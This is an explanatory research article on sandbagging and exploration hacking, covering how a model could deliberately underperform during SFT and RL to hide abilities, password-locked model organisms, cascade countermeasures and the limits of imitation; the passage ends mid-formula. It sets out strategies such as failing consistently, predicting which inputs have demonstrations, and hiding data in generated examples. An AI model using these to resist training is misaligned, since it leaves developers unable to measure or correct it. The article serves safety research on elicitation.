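# The limits of imitation and the return of exploration hacking in later reinforcement learning

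## Imitation, reinforcement learning and deliberate underexploration

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further for the work they want it to do, mainly using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked answers from a demonstrator, which may be a person or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

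Developers use SFT and RL to improve models and also to find out what they can already do, which asking them does not always reveal. This second use, called elicitation, matters most if a model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. A model might do this because scoring well on a dangerous task would lead to restrictions. Both methods look like remedies for sandbagging, but SFT demonstrations are limited by the demonstrator's ability, and RL can only work on attempts that the model itself produces.

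### Learning from a demonstrator

SFT starts from pairs of a prompt x and the demonstrator's answer y, which consists of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. For each pair, training tries to lower the negative log-probability of the answer:

loss(x, y) = − Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrator's next token, given the prompt and the demonstrator's answer up to that point. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the total loss, so most of the adjustment comes from tokens that the model would rarely have produced itself.

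This formula doesn't include correctness, so if the demonstrator makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, the mistake is a target like any other token. It also doesn't include the model's own answers, because the text is fixed before training starts. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the demonstrator's. This is the basis for the demonstrator ceiling, the claim that imitation raises performance to the demonstrator's level and no further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, states the claim without qualification, describing the performance of models that imitate human reasoning as "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". The paper gives this as a reason for trying RL without imitation, but how firm the cap is remains open to argument.

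### Learning from attempts

RL needs prompts and a way of marking answers, such as a known solution to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. A trajectory is a complete attempt, including any reasoning and tool use. Exploration is the variety of trajectories a model samples during training.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of G attempts, and the scoring procedure gives them rewards r_1 to r_G. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

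A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then samples new attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* also fits SFT and RL into one expression, in which the update is an average of weighted directions, each of which would make some piece of text more likely. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed collection and the weight is always 1, while in GRPO, the text comes from the current model and the weight depends on the reward.

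*DeepSeek-R1* describes runs with 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per training step. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

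If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero. No attempt becomes more or less likely because of its reward, so the model learns nothing from the prompt's rewards. The same is true if all 16 attempts succeed. Varied attempts don't change this, since even 16 very different wrong proofs each get an advantage of zero.

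This is common in ordinary training. When He and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, 28 to 45 percent of groups had practically no variation in reward. Some RL recipes discard such groups, as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does by requiring at least one right and one wrong answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as beneficial because it concentrates training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. That description is fair for a model that is trying. But if a model holds back, its sampled attempts determine where that edge appears to be, and a problem it could solve but never does can't be distinguished from one it is unable to solve.

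A model that holds back to keep RL from changing its behavior would have to fail very consistently, because even occasional successes give RL something to reinforce. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15 percent of the time. With 32 such problems per step, an average of nearly five groups per step contain a success, and each pushes the model strongly towards it. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, such a group turns up about once in twenty steps. Like GRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that judges attempts against a separately trained estimate of expected reward, cannot reinforce a trajectory that never occurs.

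Developers often use SFT first and then RL. The initial SFT stage, called the warm start, sets the point from which RL begins, and the change from SFT to RL is called the switch. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results with and without a warm start. Its first model, R1-Zero, skipped SFT, and RL alone raised its average score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on thousands of demonstrations in a more readable style, then ran RL, followed by another round of each. The warm start mostly improved how R1 presented its reasoning. With a model that underperforms on purpose, the warm start would instead serve to get good attempts into the sample at all.

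### Exploration hacking

A model that understood the procedure above could, in principle, use it. Exploration hacking is the name for a model's strategic alteration of its own exploration in order to influence what RL makes of it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, turn this into a definition with two conditions. They begin with the set of models that the developer hopes training will reach, for example all those that score above some threshold. A target trajectory is one that some model in this set would produce with high probability. A model outside the set is exploration hacking if it meets both conditions:

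1. Systematic under-sampling. On a non-negligible part of the training prompts, the model produces target trajectories with extremely low probability, so that the updates hardly ever have one to work with.
2. Latent capability. The model is nevertheless able to produce them. Either a prompt with a similar meaning brings them out readily, or a small change to the model's weights does.

The second condition distinguishes exploration hacking from failure on a problem that is simply too hard, but it is the looser of the two. It leaves open how similar the other prompt must be and how small the change in weights. With enough further training, almost any model will acquire a skill it lacked, so at some point the training has taught the skill rather than revealed it. Jang and colleagues propose these tests as possible heuristics and invite better ones.

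The two formal conditions are also loose in that neither requires the model to act strategically. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident, with its skill intact, would satisfy both. Calling the behaviour strategic in an experiment therefore requires further evidence, such as reasoning in which the model weighs how its answers will change it. According to Jang and colleagues, the full behaviour requires a model to recognise that it is in training, tend to reason strategically about that fact, find a strategy that works, carry it out reliably, and keep it up while RL pushes the other way. They trained their own models to underperform, and they say it is an open question under what circumstances the behaviour would arise by itself.

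In complete underexploration, the model avoids all high-reward trajectories. The reward curve stays flat, the run seems to have failed, and the developer may conclude that the model cannot learn the task. In partial underexploration, the reward rises, and Jang and colleagues divide this case by motive. A model may let its reward grow to a level well below its best and stay there, for example by improving a little on a weapons-related task while stopping short of the proficiency that would get it shut down. Or it may collect nearly full reward while choosing, among the successful trajectories, those that preserve some preference of its own. The first kind is relevant to the demonstrator ceiling, and "partial underexploration" refers to that kind unless otherwise stated. It is also harder to notice than complete underexploration, because the reward curve in most successful training runs also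 climbs and then levels off.

A model can sandbag outside training, for example by giving answers it knows are wrong on a single test. Exploration hacking happens only during RL, where it is one way to keep sandbagging from being trained away. A model can also exploration hack without underperforming, by steering towards its own preferences while still earning full reward.

Gradient hacking, which Evan Hubinger discussed in 2019, differs from exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues describe it as a model using its own reasoning to make gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) change it in particular ways, by manipulating the loss directly. An exploration hacker instead changes the data that gradient descent uses. A model can't do this in SFT when the worked answers come from somebody else, because there is no exploration to alter. To resist, it would need some other means,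 of which gradient hacking is the most drastic.

### Password-locked models

To test remedies for hidden competence, researchers deliberately build models whose hidden competence they know. These are called model organisms, after the flies and mice used in biology. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used SFT to train a strong model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the prompts with weak answers had another irrelevant sentence in its place, so that the model had to learn the specific password rather than react to any odd addition.

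The resulting model performs well with the password and badly without it. The experimenters then tried to recover the good performance on four main tasks by training the model further without the password.

| Task | Problems | Strong base model | Weak base model | Best demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: write programs that solve set problems | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's answers |
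| MATH: solve mathematics problems step by step | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's answers |
| Code critiques: explain why a program is wrong | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
| MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct labels |

Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the weak models to imitate the strong model's answers, because a small model such as Pythia-1B often makes no meaningful attempt at the task without this training. The weak models then produced poor but recognisable attempts, much like what a developer could get from an unskilled human writer.

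The paper measured its results against the locked model's score with the password, which is the share of held-out problems the model gets right when it sees the password and gives its most probable answer. This score shows what the model can do in response to some prompt, and so how much there is for an elicitation method to recover. The model might do better with tools, or with training that teaches it something new. The paper calls this score the ceiling, meaning the locked model's ceiling and not the demonstrator's.

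The 2024 results are dated. They concern models of about seven billion parameters or fewer that did not reason at length before answering, and the RL experiments did not use GRPO. The lock was also mild, because a locked model without its password simply imitates the weak model and has no strategy for preserving this behavior during RL. The weak model had learned from the strong one, so it occasionally produced a good answer that RL could reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real model with hidden abilities might not produce such answers.

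Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to follow particular strategies of underperformance. In one case the model learned to write code that runs but contains logical bugs whenever the problem includes an import line from a toolkit common in safety evaluations. It passed about 65 percent of test cases without that line and about 20 percent with it. The line switches bad performance on, which is the reverse of what a password does. RL recovered much of the hidden ability in many of the 2024 models, but not in the most firmly locked of the 2026 models. Experimenters produced the behaviour in both sets of models, so these results don't show how often a model would come to behave like this unaided.

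### Eighty, twenty and fifty

Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems but solves only 20, and its developer doesn't know it can solve the other 60. The developer finds a demonstrator who solves 50 problems, all among the model's 80, and fine-tunes the model on the demonstrator's answers. The model's score rises to 50, the level implied by the ceiling claim. The developer then switches to RL. The model can still solve 30 more problems, but it has seen no correct demonstrations for them. The example leaves open what would raise its score from 50 to 80.

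A model can score 50 at the switch in very different ways. It might solve each of the 80 problems it is capable of solving in five of every eight attempts. Nearly every group of 16 attempts on those problems would then contain both successes and failures, giving GRPO plenty to reinforce. Or the model might always solve the demonstrator's 50 problems and never solve the other 30. Every group would then be uniform, and RL would get no signal from any of the 100 problems, including the 30 that the model is able to solve.

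## Three views of what a warm start achieves

In the example, the warm start raised the number of problems the model solved from 20 to 50, leaving 30 that it could solve but had not seen demonstrated. Researchers disagree about what happens to those 30 after the switch to RL. Some expect the demonstrations to have weakened the model's habit of holding back so much that RL finds the rest easily. Others think the habit can survive, but only on problems above the demonstrator's level. A few suspect that strategic behavior by the model gets too much attention, since imitation can fall short for many ordinary reasons even when the model is trying its best.

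Nearly all of this work is argument rather than experiment, and most of it comes from a few people who cite each other and comment on each other's drafts. Sometimes the same writer gives both the best case for a view and the best objection to it.

### What SFT and RL each take for granted

The disagreement goes back to a distinction that Evan Hubinger drew in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He was concerned that a model might deliberately underperform on capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried. A developer learns little from counting such a model's right answers, because the test doesn't penalize deliberate wrong ones. Training the model on the task first should help by removing deliberate failure. But Hubinger argued that the developer then has to make a different assumption, which depends on the kind of training.

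If the training is RL, the developer has to assume that the model isn't exploration hacking. Hubinger imagines training a model, inside an isolated test environment, to rent cloud computers and train other models on them. If the model never does this during training, its low score afterwards could reflect either inability or exploration hacking.

If the developer uses SFT on examples written in advance and drawn from the same distribution as the test questions, they need to assume only that the model isn't gradient hacking. In Hubinger's example of gradient hacking, a model reliably keeps its commitments and commits to failing badly if it notices that its goals have changed. Any change to the goals would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would tend not to change them. He considers this very difficult, because the model would need to predict the effects of arbitrary changes to its own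 thinking. He expects SFT-based evaluations to stay trustworthy until models are well past human ability, except when a model can edit its own weights or record its commitments in a database.

Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, gives a simpler reason for similar confidence. A language model has a lot of control over what it writes, and can lie or answer in lower case when asked. It has much less control over the changes gradient descent makes to it, because the calculation doesn't pass through its reasoning. Roger allows that a clever enough model might still find a way to influence those changes.

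The confidence also depends on the model not writing the examples itself. Jang and colleagues mention generalization hacking, a relative of exploration hacking in which the model writes the SFT data and hides information in it. The data passes the developer's filters, but training on it changes how the model behaves in other situations.

SFT looks like the safer method, then, but it needs someone to produce the answers, whereas RL also works on tasks that people can mark but can't do. Hubinger suggested a compromise that amounts to a warm start, in which developers fine-tune on weak examples that people can write, then use RL to draw out stronger ones. He thinks this could work as long as the model can't reliably predict how hard a given case would be for a human to demonstrate, and so can't identify when it is safe to hold back.

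He also gives a case where the compromise breaks down. A developer wants a model to look for signs of deception in the internal workings of models, and has demonstrations of such deception in other models. The developer then asks the model to inspect itself. If the model is deceptive and nobody has caught it, it can work out that nobody could demonstrate this case, so it can report finding nothing without contradicting any example it has seen.

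In a run with a warm start, the developer relies on the model not gradient hacking during SFT and not exploration hacking during RL. Hubinger thinks gradient hacking will remain unlikely for a long time. People disagree about whether the SFT stage leaves the model any less able to exploration hack once RL begins.

### Demonstrations break the strategy

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the password-locked models, gives the most hopeful answer in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025). Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. Greenblatt proposes training the model to imitate high-quality human examples of the same kind of task before starting RL. He argues that the model then has to explore strategies at least as good as the human ones. RL samples attempts from the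 model as changed by SFT, so they now include trajectories like the demonstrator's.

That only gets the model to the demonstrator's level. For anything higher, Greenblatt relies on a possible chain reaction, which he calls a cascade:

1. The model holds back on many kinds of behaviour, so RL doesn't sample the good trajectories.
2. A good trajectory of one kind turns up anyway, because a demonstrator supplies it or because the model slips.
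3. Training makes that trajectory more likely. Since the model was avoiding it on purpose, the update may also weaken whatever makes the model hold back elsewhere.
4. The model starts to sample other good trajectories that it had been avoiding, including some that nobody demonstrated.
5. RL reinforces these as well, which makes the model hold back still less, and so on.

The argument depends on step 3, which Greenblatt poses as an open question: when training corrects one case of deliberate avoidance, how much does the correction spread to the others?

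He doesn't put numbers on this, but an invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose the model solves each of the 30 undemonstrated problems in one attempt out of 10,000, only through slips, and RL makes 16 attempts at every problem in each pass through the set. The model then solves one of the 30 about once every 21 passes. If reinforcing a success affects only the problem it came from, the model has to slip separately on each of the other 29, and it takes about 2,500 passes on average to solve every problem at least once. Suppose instead that each reinforced success also makes the model ten times as likely to solve each of the others. The second success then comes about two passes after the first. After that, the model solves around four of the remaining problems in a single pass, and it has stopped holding back on all of them within thirty passes of the start.

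A warm start speeds this up because it doesn't depend on slips. The demonstrator's 50 answers cover at least 30 problems that the model had been failing on purpose, so SFT corrects at least 30 cases of avoidance before RL sampling begins.

To stop the cascade, the model would have to show some good behaviour while never sampling the rest, and reinforcing the behaviour it shows would have to leave its avoidance of the rest intact. Greenblatt thinks such a policy might be difficult to maintain. In the example, the model would have to keep solving the demonstrator's 50 problems and fail the other 30 in almost every one of thousands of attempts, though nobody has told it which problems are in which group.

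Greenblatt is particularly interested in critics, models whose job is to find flaws in another model's work. Developers can plant flaws and train the critic to report them. A deliberately unhelpful critic would report only the flaws that it judged a human might know about. But it might leave out a planted flaw because it wrongly judged that no human could have spotted it. Training would then correct the kind of omission that the critic had judged safe. Greenblatt suggests that this correction could spread to flaws that human critics really can't find.

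His argument also implies that, if training on demonstrations works against holding back in general, a strong model might do better after training on a few middling demonstrations than on a great many. A few would be enough to break the habit of failing, but not enough to teach the model the demonstrator's limits. Greenblatt's own experiments with password-locked models did little to settle this.

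Greenblatt says only that it is "possible" that a cascade would make exploration hacking hard even for behaviour that no human would ever produce, and he lists whether cascades happen at all as something to investigate. He also sees a practical problem with reasoning models, which may write very long chains of reasoning before they answer. People find it hard to write such chains by hand, and he says it is unclear how good a human attempt would need to be to force exploration. If models came to reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese, demonstrations might not work at all.

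The argument is attractive because it holds even when the demonstrator is worse than the model. It assumes that the model makes mistakes and that these mistakes harm it, so the argument is harder to apply to a model that makes none.

### The demonstrator's level as a floor

Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), set out what a developer can actually count on. Given enough demonstrations, on roughly the inputs that matter, fine-tuning guarantees performance up to the lower of two levels:

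guaranteed level = min(demonstrator's level, level at which the model can imitate)

They give the example of a developer who fine-tunes a model on a chess grandmaster's moves. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play that well before. If it now plays like a grandmaster, that may be its limit, or it may have been superhuman all along. In the same way, after a warm start from a demonstrator who solves 50 problems, a model that could solve 80 and a model that could solve only 50 would both score 50, so the developer couldn't tell them apart by score.

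SFT rules out scores below 50, which makes the demonstrator's level a floor. That level can also be a ceiling, and a model can stay at 50 for both reasons at once, because SFT doesn't rule out a model that deliberately goes no higher.

What happens next depends on what the demonstrations changed in the model. Stastny and Shlegeris simplify this to a global decision about whether to sandbag in general and a local decision about whether to sandbag on this type of input. Ideally, the demonstrations change the global decision. But they might only teach the model that sandbagging on chess questions is a bad idea, or give it something like a reflex to answer chess questions well. All three changes improve its play on the training questions, so the developer can't tell from better play which one occurred.

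Stastny and Shlegeris take the cascade seriously and describe their own version. A developer samples many answers to each question from a weaker model it trusts, then fine-tunes the suspect model on the best ones. If these are sometimes better than the answers the suspect model has been producing, training pushes against its sandbagging, and the model may explore better actions, which would give RL more to reinforce. They think this could be very effective, depending mainly on whether the model stops sandbagging more widely or only learns what the demonstrations look like.

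They give reasons on both sides. A language model has no obvious way to store a list of the inputs the demonstrations cover. It would have to predict consistently, from each input alone, whether good performance is unavoidable there, and it would be hard to do this within a single forward pass (the calculation that produces one token). But demonstrations may be easy to spot if they are much worse than the model's own best work, or if the model can recognise text it didn't write.

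Fine-tuning could even help the model find the boundary. At each input, the model might predict whether a demonstration is likely to exist, and sandbag if it predicts not. Whenever it is wrong about a training input, SFT corrects it. The model gradually learns which inputs are likely to have demonstrations and keeps sandbagging on the rest. Stastny and Shlegeris call this a crude form of gradient hacking. It is much less demanding than the kind Hubinger had in mind, because the model doesn't need to foresee how changes to its weights will affect it.

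Greenblatt concedes to this side that training a critic on planted flaws wouldn't necessarily bring out a criticism that the critic is very confident no human could have made, even if a human would understand it once it was written down. In this case the model doesn't succeed by accident, so in the invented numbers above, its success rate on the 30 problems would be practically zero instead of one in 10,000, and multiplying it by ten would achieve nothing.

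The prospects also differ by task. According to Stastny and Shlegeris, exploration hacking is easiest when the model already knows the action that would earn the reward, and when that action is so unlike the alternatives that random variation in sampling won't find it. They imagine a model that, while learning from the Linux operating system's code, has found a security flaw nobody else knows about. The developer rewards the model for breaking into a Linux machine. As long as the model reliably avoids using the flaw, RL has no successful use of it to reinforce. Roger gives a more extreme example, a password that AI systems would one day use to signal each other to begin a rebellion. A developer might be able to recognise the password by feeding it to the systems and watching what they do, but the systems' own attempts will never contain it. A warm start doesn't help here, because the demonstrator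 doesn't know the password either.

The model's task is harder if either condition fails. If it doesn't know which of ten approaches to a problem is best, it can't deliberately avoid the best one. It can pick one arbitrarily and stick to it, so that neither it nor RL learns which is better, but this prevents it from gaining an ability rather than hiding one it has. If a good solution resembles a mediocre one, reinforcing the mediocre one may also make the good one more likely, so the model may have to avoid both.

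Stastny and Shlegeris are therefore pessimistic about getting a model to reveal something specific that it knows and wants to keep secret, such as a signal for colluding with other models. They are not too concerned about a model that deliberately fails to become, say, a better safety researcher, since it would keep doing good work by accident. They admit that this conclusion may seem counterintuitive. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, countermeasures that make the model explore could teach it things it didn't previously know, and the developer would then overestimate what it had been hiding.

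On this reasoning, the model might or might not manage to avoid giving correct answers to the 30 mathematics problems. If it finds the solution as soon as it reads the question, it can avoid writing it down. If it needs to try several approaches before one works, it has to avoid every line of reasoning that might lead to the answer, or find the answer and then report a different one.

Stastny and Shlegeris say they are highly uncertain overall, and they expect careful countermeasures to lower the risk substantially. Their claim that SFT guarantees no more than the demonstrator's level of 50 is hard to dispute, because no term in the SFT loss refers to anything better than the demonstrator's answer. But this isn't a reason to expect the model to stay at 50. To do so, it would have to identify roughly where the demonstrator's ability ends and hold its performance there even as RL rewards better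 answers.

### Ordinary limits of imitation

Hubinger had named gradient hacking as the main way for SFT to fail, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) argues that "more boring failures" are a greater worry. The essay examines whether a developer can treat a model's score after training as an upper limit on what the model will do in use. This requires a training signal that penalises underperformance, and training that removes what the signal penalises. Imitation can fail both conditions without the model intending it.

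The signal fails when the demonstrator's way of doing a task isn't the best way for the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks attempted by both people and AI agents, the agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the people did and generated very large amounts of branching reasoning. An agent that learned to work like a person might well do worse. Stastny and Shlegeris similarly argue, in discussing hacking, that a model that fails after training on human demonstrations might have succeeded by dividing up the task in its own way.

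On this view, the model in the example may need methods that the demonstrator never uses to score 80. It may now score 50 because SFT has replaced those methods with the demonstrator's, which don't suit it. RL could in principle find the better methods again, but the essay points out that the space of strategies may be too large to search. It gives the example of steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, which can be done in very many ways. People may not be able to guess which of them a model is good at.

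Models may also have advantages that no demonstrator shares. For instance, a model might recognise who runs an anonymous social media account from the style and content of the posts, and use this to persuade another model that the situation is real and not a test. Developers can partly compensate with effort, since a person can spend a week preparing an action that an agent would produce in five minutes. The essay therefore suggests that demonstrations may become inadequate on all tasks only when models are far beyond human ability, although they could fall short on particular tasks much earlier.

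Training may fail even with a good signal. Redwood Research starts from an optimistic argument. A model that sandbags reasons roughly that it is being tested and should do badly to look safe. The argument treats removing this reasoning as a simple change, like removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which training can do with very few examples (around ten, by Roger's estimate). If sandbagging is as simple to remove, a small set of demonstrations might be enough.

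The essay then gives reasons to doubt this. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a developer who can afford only a handful may have too few for SFT to bring out the ability. If a model holds back only rarely, this adds very little to the average loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to stop, even though the rare task may be the one that matters.

Training might also fail to converge on weights that perform the task well. The essay's example is a model with a deeply recurrent architecture, which carries an internal state from step to step and learns by updating that state instead of its weights. Such a model might acquire the ability to learn over days and turn out to be able to learn over a month as well. The developer couldn't easily train it to show that it can learn over a month, because methods for training recurrent networks work poorly on very long sequences. This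 worry applies only if developers build such models, so it doesn't explain why an ordinary language model would stop at 50.

Later work on training supports the suspicion of imitation. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2026) reports many cases in which a higher score after SFT did not lead to better performance after RL, and finds that high SFT scores can reflect a bias towards simpler or more uniform data. A developer who chose the warm start with the best score could therefore end up with a worse model, even without sandbagging. Stastny still describes fine-tuning on another model's outputs as apparently a central technique against exploration hacking, but reports that it often causes substantial degradation.

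A model could still also be holding back. Redwood Research discusses exploration hacking and argues that it might often be easy to deal with, because if a model never tries a promising strategy, a person can suggest it and see whether the model follows it. This works only if the person can think of the strategy, so it doesn't help with Greenblatt's superhuman criticisms.

A strategic model could exploit the ordinary limits of imitation. Stastny and Shlegeris credit Roger with observing that it could limit its sandbagging to the parts of a task where an approach peculiar to AI systems would help. It would then work and score much like a competent person. To a developer, it would look just like a model doing its best with the human methods it had learned. A score that stops at the demonstrator's level is therefore weak evidence either for or against sandbagging.

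### Where the views part

Four questions separate these views, and experiments can say something about each of them.

One question is how firm the demonstrator ceiling is. If SFT on a demonstrator who solves 50 problems tends to produce a model that solves 60, then SFT draws out some hidden competence before RL begins, which leaves less for the floor argument to explain. If the ceiling is firm, everything above 50 has to come from RL. Given the ordinary limits of imitation, SFT could also leave the model below 50, or below what it could have reached by its own methods.

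The model might reach 50 by using its own competence on the kinds of problem the demonstrator solves, or by copying the demonstrator's methods, including their errors and style. A cascade is more plausible if the model uses its own competence, because training that brings out one suppressed ability may also bring out others. If the model has mostly copied the demonstrator's methods, RL has to start from those methods and improve on them.

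Another question is how widely the update generalises, which is step 3 of the cascade and the difference between a global and a local change. In the example with invented numbers, varying only this gave results from under thirty passes to about 2,500. Brown, Kirch and colleagues approach exploration hacking through this question. They treat it as one example of an undesired behaviour and analyse how RL removes such behaviours.

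The last question is whether the model can treat the two stages differently. Hubinger's compromise assumes that it can't reliably tell which cases a human could demonstrate. Greenblatt's cascade assumes that it will sometimes get this wrong. A strategy can survive above the floor only if the model gets it right nearly every time, whether by judging how hard a problem would be for people or by noticing that a piece of text isn't its own. If the ordinary limits of imitation explain the score of 50, the answer doesn't matter, because a model that isn't holding back has no reason to treat the stages differently.

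## How far imitation can carry a model past its demonstrator

In the running example, SFT on the answers of someone who solves 50 problems can produce a model that solves more or fewer than 50. The model would solve exactly 50 if training minimized the SFT loss perfectly, but real training never does.

### Where the ceiling comes from

For a prompt x, let q(y | x) be the probability that the demonstrator gives the answer y, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the token-by-token loss adds up to −log p(y | x). Its average over the answers that the demonstrator might give is

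−Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term, H(q) = −Σ_y q(y | x) log q(y | x), is the entropy of the demonstrator's answers, which measures how much they vary. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't change it. The second term, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)], is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model and the demonstrator give every answer with the same probability. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer, including the wrong ones, as often as the demonstrator does.

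Suppose the demonstrator gives the right answer to a question 60 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. A model that does the same has an average loss of about 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and the wrong one 10 percent has a higher average loss, about 0.98, so SFT would make it less accurate. The same problem affects agents that learn to act by watching an expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes copying a fallible expert's mistakes as a core limitation of methods that don't allow for them.

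Developers often collect answers from many demonstrators, in which case q is the average of their probabilities. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that matches this average can't outscore the best demonstrator. An expected score is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the model's score is the average of the demonstrators' scores.

The proof assumes that the model has unlimited data, that it can represent any set of probabilities, and that every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any question. It also assumes that the model draws its answers with the probabilities it learned. The model may do better if any of these assumptions fails. With limited data, it may learn the rule behind the right answers before it learns the errors, which look like exceptions to the rule. A model with limited capacity may be unable to learn the exceptions. If demonstrators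 mostly answer questions they understand, the average gives more weight to people who know the answers. The assumption about drawing answers is the easiest to break, because a developer can change how the model draws them with one setting after training.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

That setting is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it picks a token. At temperature 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

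On half of a set of problems, a hypothetical demonstrator is right 60 percent of the time and scatters the errors over many wrong answers. On the other half, the demonstrator is right 20 percent of the time, gives the same wrong answer 50 percent of the time, and scatters the remaining 30 percent. The table shows how a perfect imitator would score at three temperatures, assuming that each answer is a single token and each scattered wrong answer has a probability of 1 percent.

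| Temperature | First half | Second half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the demonstrator) | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 14% | 56% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At temperature 0 the model beats its demonstrator by 10 points because its scattered errors have averaged out, not because it has learned anything the demonstrator didn't know. On problems where half of the answers made the same error, all of them now do, and the model no longer solves problems it used to solve one time in five. The intermediate temperature does best here because it removes the scattered errors without letting the common one take over completely.

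In the running example, this kind of gain is possible only if the demonstrator is inconsistent. If the demonstrator solves the same 50 problems every time and gives the same wrong answers to the other 50, there are no random errors to average out. A score at temperature 0 also doesn't carry over directly to RL, because sampling at temperature 0 produces identical attempts, and RL learns nothing from those.

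Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on chess. They trained transformers of 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game, using data from about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating, and the training data contained no ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At temperature 1, they did not surpass the players they were trained on, as the proof predicts.

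By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's average chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, where the gain sometimes exceeded 5 points. This fits the idea that weaker players mostly play reasonable moves and blunder at different moments, so a vote among them avoids many blunders.

A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not get past 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. They found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, which supports this explanation, though they tested only three models. They also say that their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond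 human experts, since their models only remove errors.

The same mathematics applies to a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues prove that if one expert knows every answer but sometimes picks at random, the model always outperforms the expert at a low enough temperature. A demonstrator with a real misconception is different, because the misconception recurs and soon becomes the most likely answer.

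### Demonstrators who know different things

A vote would not remove errors that many people share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what else could make a model better than its sources. They invented a world of people, places and other entities so that no model could have read about them before. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs the experts wrote.

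When the experts' errors were independent, the results resembled those in chess. After training on 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, GPT-2 answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20 percent at temperature 1.

Abreu and colleagues then gave the experts specialities. Each knew either 1 or 10 percent of the facts overall and wrote mostly about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect. It improved as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. For the case of two experts, the paper derives a condition that must hold for the model to beat both:

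E_x [(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

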